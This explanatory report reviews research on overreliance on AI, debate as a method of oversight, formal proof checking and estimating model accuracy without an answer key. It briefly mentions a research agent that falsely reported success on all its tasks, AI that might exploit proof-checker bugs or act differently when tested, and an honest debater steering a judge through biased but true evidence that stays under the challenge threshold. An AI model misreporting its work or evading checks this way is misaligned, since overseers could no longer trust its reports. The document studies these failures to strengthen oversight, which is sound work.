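The fullest displays helped most when the AI was right but did harm when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Only the search results with quotations clearly improved overall accuracy, to 73.3%.

The likely reason is that a quotation can be useful even when the AI misreads it. Suppose a sentence says that a museum opened in 1987. The AI finds a page saying the museum was finished in 1987 and opened in 1989, but rates the sentence accurate. A rater who sees the verdict and a fluent explanation may stop there, while one who sees only the quotation has to draw a conclusion and may notice the second date. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of overreliance cannot separate these cases, because it counts the AI's whole output as wrong if the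 verdict is wrong.

Raters who saw the AI's confidence beside its verdict still did worse when the AI was wrong. The display described a confidence of 65% as "low", so these sentences should all have carried that warning.

In a further experiment, a majority vote of people who saw the quotations raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%. Some of them had taken part before, so practice may explain part of the gain. In a later round, individuals working unaided scored 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Showing individuals the quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and the full display with verdicts and confidence reduced it. A hospital or publisher that adopted the best display for beginners would therefore have to keep testing it as its staff gained experience.

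### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues studied people who had even less basis for judging the AI's answers. In their first experiment, 192 participants each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, talked to GPT-3.5 and then answered again. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. When asked directly, it answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

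Participants began at 55% correct, close to chance, and ended at 71%. They would have scored 75% by copying the AI every time. Judged by their total score, they relied on it too little, even though they followed many of its wrong answers. Someone who began undecided and shifted by the average amount would have ended up 82% confident in the AI's answer when it was right and 69% confident when it was wrong.

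Half of the participants first read the AI's arguments for both options. This did not detectably improve their overall accuracy, but they did better than the others on questions where the AI's own answer was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the AI's first answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the AI simply switched to the right answer. In 40, the participant got the AI to contradict itself, pieced together information from several questions, or both. Looking for contradictions will not expose a system whose wrong answers are consistent with each other.

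The second experiment gave people more time and access to other sources. Over several weeks, 106 paid freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question they stated their confidence, read an answer from GPT-4 that was again right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Accuracy was 73% with the research questions and 74% without them. This may be because many of the research questions were unhelpful, as experts thought only about 40% of them would help.

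People became more confident in the AI's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. This happened even in the second wave of the study, which offered participants a $15 bonus for each right answer. Someone who weighs evidence well should, on average, become less confident in a wrong answer after investigating it.

For example, if Hugo looks up the rule the AI cited and finds that it exists, he may feel reassured. But the AI missed an exception, and he has not looked for one. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes.

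The experiment does not prove that bias was the cause, because non-experts may misunderstand legal sources whatever they expect to find. The best comparison would be people who did the same research without seeing the AI's answer, but there were only ten of them. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the larger group, and two scored 50% and 58%.

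Recchia and colleagues also argue that people defer more when they believe a system knows more than they do, and that even guessing what it would say could influence them. This is plausible, but everyone in the study received the same description of the AI, so the results cannot show how much believing it knew more affected them. Researchers could test this by giving two groups identical answers and telling only one group that the answers came from an AI that outperforms lawyers.

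### Hearing two AIs argue

Hugo would not have to think of the exception himself if a second AI had a reason to point it out. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a method of oversight in 2018. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them, in the hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie.

The largest recent test with people is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Its 507 participants judged pairs of statements about scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the participants held a false general belief about the topic, for example that no supersonic aircraft had ever existed. In the main comparison, some participants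 read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while others questioned a single copy that argued for either the true or the false statement.

| | Debate (92 people) | Single adviser (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
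| Average confidence, before and after | 58 and 68 | 57 and 73 |

Debate changed almost five times as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The single adviser changed more minds but left people slightly less accurate and much more confident, so judging the two by confidence would have favored the adviser.

However, debate did not make people reliable. Guessing between two options gives 50%, and a score of 53 out of 92 is not clearly better. People who began with the false general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most were still wrong. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges in threes and weighted each vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

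An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller gain. In it, 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judged specific claims about the disease. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and both groups gained about 7 points. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

Prior beliefs mattered more with the single adviser. When it argued against a correct answer, 39.5% of the mainstream group's answers stayed correct, compared with 60.9% of the sceptics'. Mainstream views did not protect people from a persuasive case against a particular fact, and may have made them more willing to accept an argument that cited scientific sources.

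Both studies compare debate with an adviser that is wrong about half the time, which makes debate look good. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out that beating such an adviser only shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing the wrong side half the time. Hugo's real alternative is an AI that chooses its own answer and is usually right. Recchia and colleagues made that comparison and detected no overall gain from hearing both sides. In the DeepMind study, raters who saw the AI argue for both verdicts did not follow its mistakes, but they didn't benefit when it was right either. They had about twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored it.

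*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also cautions that most of the positive findings on debate come from experiments where the debaters could see reference material that the judge could not. Debate may therefore help mainly by giving the judge quotations from that material. A judge who has every document but cannot follow the reasoning might gain much less.

### How an honest debater can steer the judge

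A debate that ends in the right verdict can still influence what else the judge believes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is, using only true statements, while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance is the cause. Because the debate is only about safety, the opponent may have no reason to dispute that suggestion.

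They support the argument with a mathematical model in which a debater reports a series of probabilities and an opponent can challenge any that are provably inaccurate. Suppose the opponent can prove only errors of at least 5 percentage points. A debater who shifts every estimate by 2 points in the same direction will survive each challenge and still win, but over many rounds the consistent lean reveals more and more about a question outside the debate. Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge the average error over a run of rounds. Random errors tend to cancel out, so over 25 rounds the smallest provable lean falls from 5 points to 1, but this requires more checking.

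The model has no human judges, and it measures how much the debate reveals about the hidden question, not whether anyone forms a false belief. It still shows a gap in the experiments on debate, because a judge who correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe has relied appropriately by the usual score, even if they now blame the wrong people. Researchers could detect this by asking judges about the cause before and after the debate. Carro and colleagues did something similar when they asked 89 other participants about a statement related to the one debated, but they were looking for benefits, not manipulation.

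### Whether the results carry over to harder questions

All these experiments measure reliance using questions with known answers, but they are meant to find methods for questions whose answers nobody knows. They therefore depend on the assumption that the same methods will work for both.

The best argument for the assumption is that the participants don't have the answers either. A question that lawyers can settle looks much the same to Hugo as one they can't. If a display makes him accept verdicts without reading the evidence, it will probably do so for both kinds of question. Results about behaviour, such as the effect of showing a verdict, should therefore carry over better than results about accuracy, which also depend on what mistakes the AI makes.

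Researchers can also test a method on easy, medium and hard questions, predict how well it will work on even harder questions whose answers are known, and check the prediction. If the AI makes the same kinds of mistake at every level of difficulty, such as misreading a source or skipping a condition, people who learn to catch them on easier questions have a reasonable chance of catching them on harder ones.

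There is already evidence that such predictions can fail. In the DeepMind study, the quotations worked best on sentences where the AI's confidence was low, but other displays did better where it was higher. Someone who chose a display based on results from the easier sentences would have picked the wrong one for the harder sentences. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight methods, including debate, in which all four succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger. It also cites evidence that larger models' outputs are harder to criticise.

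The mistakes may differ in kind as well. Present systems often give themselves away by contradicting themselves, and a more capable one might not. It might also mislead on purpose, in which case past accuracy would be a poor guide. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues show that the usual score would not reveal this weakness. A judge who believes everything an honest AI says will be highly accurate without supervising it at all. They propose measuring how much a method favours truth over falsehood:

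advantage of truth = log(belief when the AI argues for the true answer) − log(belief when it argues for the false one)

If a judge gives the AI's answer a probability of 0.8 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false, the advantage is log(0.8) − log(0.6) = 0.29, using natural logarithms. A judge who believes everything scores 0, however honest the AI is. This score better predicts what would happen with a less honest system, but researchers must still know which answer is true to calculate it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warn that methods that score well may work only where the true answer is known.

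The answer key can also be the least reliable part of the experiment. Suppose that experts answer 90 of 100 two-option questions correctly, and the AI answers 96 correctly, including the ten that the experts got wrong. Scored against the experts' key, the AI appears to make 14 mistakes, but ten of those are the experts' mistakes. A user who accepts all the AI's answers is counted as overrelying on it 14 times instead of four. Worse, a training course that taught users to reject those ten correct answers would appear to improve their judgement.

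Jain and colleagues expect reliable expert labels to become harder to collect as AI improves. They checked single sentences instead of whole responses partly because good labels were easier to get for sentences. But accurate sentences do not guarantee a sound conclusion, as with the grant application. Legal cases where researchers can find an undisputed conclusion are also likely to be the easier ones.

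## Trust when no one can check the answer

In the experiments on sandwiching and debate, the researchers had answers that the participants didn't. People now ask AI some questions that researchers don't have answers to either. In one case from 2026, mathematicians had good reason to trust a proof that nobody could read. In another, physicists discovered that their answer key was wrong.

### A proof of 17 million lines

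On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. It is 17 million lines long, and reading one line per second without a break would take more than six months. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

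They could do this because the proof is in Lean, a language in which every step of an argument is code. A small program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and what came before. The kernel rejects a proof with even one invalid step, so it doesn't matter how Claude found the steps. People only have to check the few things that the kernel doesn't check.

The most important of these is the statement. Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement people had in mind, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. A version for all "natural numbers" looks the same but is false, because Lean counts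 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

A formal statement that is weaker than the intended theorem may be easy to prove. OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code in October 2026. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. A reader who knew only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that the code covered its main theorem.

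The statement of the Riemann hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had already reviewed it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the statement more than a year before the proof, so nobody wrote it to suit what Claude could prove. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the Mathlib statement exactly.

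People also have to check the axioms, the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. A dishonest author could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, and the kernel would then accept a one-line proof of it. Rubinstein found in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The kernel itself may have faults. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's checkers in 2026, when AI became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving a theorem, though Breitner has not seen one do so unasked. In response, Breitner supervised the creation of a checker proven never to accept a false statement.

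Claude also wrote that checker, but Lean's official kernel checked the proof that it is sound. De Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the checker still depends on the software that runs it and on the consistency of set theory. A second version of the checker, written in another programming language, makes it unlikely that one software bug would affect both. When Rubinstein tested a later, 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof, all six kernels accepted it.

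Mathematicians can be confident that the hypothesis is true before they understand why. Rubinstein's guide to the proof was 265 pages long in late November and still relied on 13 statements it did not fully prove.

### A wrong answer key

Most calculations in theoretical physics have no equivalent of Lean's kernel. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from experts, each with an answer that is easy to compare but hard to guess. A typical problem would take a leading specialist about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right.

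Astra's score was lower at first, because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. In each case, the corrected solution matched Astra's. If there had been four such cases, Astra's first score would have been 45 out of 50, or 90%, instead of 98%.

The experts' errors were found only because the model's answers differed from the key. If an expert and the model had made the same mistake, the answer would have counted as right and nobody would have rechecked it. Two people who derive a long number separately will rarely reach the same wrong one, but some of the experts had used AI to help solve their own problems, which may have made shared mistakes more likely. Researchers could look for such mistakes by also reworking a random sample of the answers that matched.

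### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Without an answer key, researchers can still compare several AI systems with one another. Suppose three AI judges each label 1,000 physics derivations as valid or invalid, and let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ be their unknown accuracies. Assume that their errors are independent, so one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Assume also that each judge is as likely to misjudge a valid derivation as an invalid one.

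Judges 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *p*₁ × *p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂)

Let *c*₁₂ be twice this agreement rate minus 1. A little algebra turns it into a product with one factor for each judge:

*c*₁₂ = (2*p*₁ − 1) × (2*p*₂ − 1)

The other two pairs give similar products. Multiplying *c*₁₂ by *c*₁₃ and dividing by *c*₂₃ cancels the factors for judges 2 and 3:

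(2*p*₁ − 1)² = *c*₁₂ × *c*₁₃ / *c*₂₃

| Judges | Agreement | *c* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.62 | 0.24 |

With these figures, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, so *p*₁ = 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for judge 2 and 0.7 for judge 3. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020), a paper on combining unreliable labels, applies this method to label sources three at a time.

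The square root could also be −0.8, which would make judge 1 right only 10% of the time. Judges who were wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time would agree exactly as often as these three judges, so the researcher has to assume that these three do better than chance. The result is also only an average, so it doesn't show which of the 1,000 derivations are valid.

### Models that make the same mistakes

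The independence assumption matters most. Suppose all three judges misjudge the same 200 derivations, perhaps because they learned the same mistaken rule, and perform as before on the other 800. Their agreement rates rise to 0.792, 0.728 and 0.696.

| | True accuracy | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 72% | 91% |
| Judge 2 | 64% | 85% |
| Judge 3 | 56% | 78% |

The shared mistakes cut judge 1's accuracy from 90% to 72%, but its estimated accuracy rises slightly. In the extreme case, three copies of one model that always agree get an estimated accuracy of 100%, however often they are wrong.

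Three judges supply only three agreement rates for three unknown accuracies, so no data is left to test the assumption that their errors are independent. A fourth judge makes a test possible, because different trios should then give the same estimate of judge 1's accuracy. But if the judges are equally accurate, this test misses a blind spot common to all four. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) offers another warning sign. A judge's accuracy on 1,000 items must be a whole number divided by 1,000, so if the formula leaves a square root that can't be written as a fraction, the errors were not exactly independent. However, chance alone will cause this in most real tests, so the sign does not distinguish a harmless coincidence from a serious blind spot.

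Language models do make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

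effective votes = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation)

These three judges amount to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 effective votes. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, since frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Google models did. Adding five weaker open models to six frontier ones raised the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the original three judges.

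Unanimous agreement among models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine somewhat older models 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked how the sentences in each pair were logically related. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 people, who sometimes disagreed, so a few of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable readings.

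In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got an exam question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

The problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar errors, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same for more accurate models.

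All these studies needed an answer key to find the shared errors. Without one, researchers have to assume that models share errors to a similar degree. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) collected 82 open problems in mathematics and physics and compared submissions from seven models, with GLM-5.3, one of the seven, as the evaluator. If GLM-5.3 tends to miss a certain kind of error, it may make that error in its own submission and then accept it as the evaluator.

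When there is no answer key, a stronger model can be used to check a weaker one. In *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026) scored how closely a smaller model's output resembled, word by word, what a larger model would write. The scores helped identify wrong answers in medicine and programming, but results in mathematics were more mixed. The method can't check the strongest model, because there is no stronger one to compare it with, and it won't flag mistakes that both models tend to make.

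### Specialists who can only rule answers out

People can supply evidence that is more independent of the models, even when no one knows the answer. Suppose an AI diagnoses puzzling cases as heart, lung, nerve or blood disease. No doctor at the hospital can name the right diagnosis, but a cardiologist can often tell that a patient does not have heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate the AI's accuracy from such exclusions.

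For each case, the hospital picks one of the four specialists at random and asks whether the disease belongs to their field. A "yes" supplies an ordinary right answer. After a "no", the researcher records whether the AI had chosen the excluded disease. If the AI was right, it cannot have chosen it. If the AI was wrong, there is a one-in-three chance that the specialist excluded the very disease it chose. Exclusions therefore catch about a third of the AI's mistakes. If they catch it in 10% of cases, it is wrong in about 30% and right in 70%. For *K* options, the formula is:

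accuracy = (*K* − 1) × share of exclusions that the AI avoided − (*K* − 2)

Here that is 3 × 0.90 − 2 = 0.70. Each exclusion carries less information than a full answer, so the hospital would need about 386 exclusions to match the precision of 100 known diagnoses.

The formula requires the hospital to choose specialists at random. If the hospital instead sends each case to the specialist whose field looks most relevant, the specialists will tend to rule out the tempting wrong answers, which the AI is also likely to choose. They will then catch more than a third of the AI's mistakes, and the formula will underestimate its accuracy. The estimate can also fall by up to 6 points if 2% of exclusions wrongly rule out the true disease.

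The true answer must also be on the list. If a patient has a fifth kind of disease, all four specialists will correctly exclude their own field and the AI will be wrong whatever it chooses. The formula would still give an accuracy of 25% for such cases. This limits the method's use in research, where nobody can list every possible answer in advance.

### Records of human approval

Organisations often require a person to approve work that no one can check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed AI systems that carry out scientific research and found that almost all of them keep such a checkpoint. But a log of approvals does not show whether the reviewer could tell good work from bad. Two reviewers' logs might both show 95 of 100 reports approved, even though one reviewer reworked the main calculations and the other rejected five reports with untidy graphs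 and approved the rest unread.

A careful reviewer may also miss errors by checking the wrong thing. Ding and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people guided a coding agent by commenting on what its program displayed, without seeing the code. The agent never completed a full task, because the display did not reveal where the errors came from. In another study they cite, a research agent reported success on all eight of its tasks, but verification confirmed none of them.

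A more useful log would record what the reviewer opened and how many planted errors they caught. Reviewers also need something to inspect. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% included their code, but only 38% included the random seeds or activity logs needed to reproduce a result.

### Four definitions of calibrated trust

If nobody can measure a system's reliability, calibrated trust has to match something else. Suppose Ines, an engineer, is choosing a metal for the gates of a sea wall. An AI predicts with 95% confidence that a new alloy will last 50 years in seawater, and nobody can check that today. Her trust could match any of three things, or she could decline to put a number on it:

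| Definition | What Ines would look at |
|---|---|
| Trust matches the track record on checkable tasks | How often the AI was right about alloys with known ten-year results |
| Trust matches the strength of independent checks | Laboratory tests that do not rely on the AI |
| Trust matches later outcomes | Whether 95% of the AI's predictions at 95% confidence come true |
| No number | A statement of what people have and have not tested |

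A track record is easy to collect and gives Ines a figure, such as 96 right out of 100. Statistical methods can add a guarantee. Dhillon, Pandeva and Curth describe scores for answers, or parts of answers, that let users limit how often wrong ones get through, even if they choose the limit after seeing the scores. These guarantees depend on new questions resembling those used to set up the method.

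Good performance on tasks people can check may not carry over to tasks they can't, because the two kinds of task may differ in ways that affect performance. For example, a form of corrosion that starts after 30 years will not appear in any ten-year record. Chandra and colleagues make a similar point about physics, where a calculation with a checkable answer comes after someone has chosen a theory and a question. Skill at the calculation does not establish skill at those earlier steps. Models may also behave differently when tested.

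Ding and colleagues prefer to match trust to the strength of the independent check behind a claim. They rank formal proof checkers highest, followed by software tests and physical measurements, and put a model's own opinion near the bottom. By this standard, soaking the alloy in hot salt water for a year should raise Ines's trust more than agreement from three other AIs.

However, grading a check requires knowing how often it misses faults, which requires cases with known answers. Hot salt water might speed up rusting but not slow-growing cracks, so a test that uses it could miss them. Lean's newest checkers largely avoid this problem because their designers could prove what the checkers will accept, but nobody can prove that about a tank of salt water. This definition is still probably the most useful of the four for a single claim, because applying it requires Ines to ask what each test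 covered.

Later outcomes can test an answer without any person or model having to judge it, but Ines has to order the metal 50 years before this outcome is known. Forecasts about nearer events would give her results sooner, but they may provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By the formula for effective votes, the three models count as about 1.2 independent models. If they share a mistaken belief about seawater, many of their predictions could fail together after years of apparent success.

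Ines could instead report that the alloy did not rust in the laboratory, that nobody has tested it for slow cracking, and that she cannot estimate the probability that it will last 50 years. This avoids false precision, such as the 91% that the agreement formula gave a judge who was right 72% of the time. But she still has to order something, and if the alloy saves £2 million and a failure would cost £20 million, it is worth choosing only if the chance of failure is below 10%. If she orders it, she is treating the chance as below 10%, even if she reports no number.

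But she only needs enough evidence to tell whether the risk is above or below 10%, not an exact figure. Disagreement between AIs can help provide that evidence. Suppose two of them answer 100 yes-or-no questions about how alloys will age, and they disagree on 26. One of them must be wrong each time they disagree, so at least 26 of their 200 answers are wrong and their average accuracy is at most 87%, however many errors they share. Unless Ines has a reason to prefer one of them, she cannot count on either being right 90% of the time. If they had agreed on all 100 questions, their average accuracy could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%, because they could have been wrong together on any number of them.
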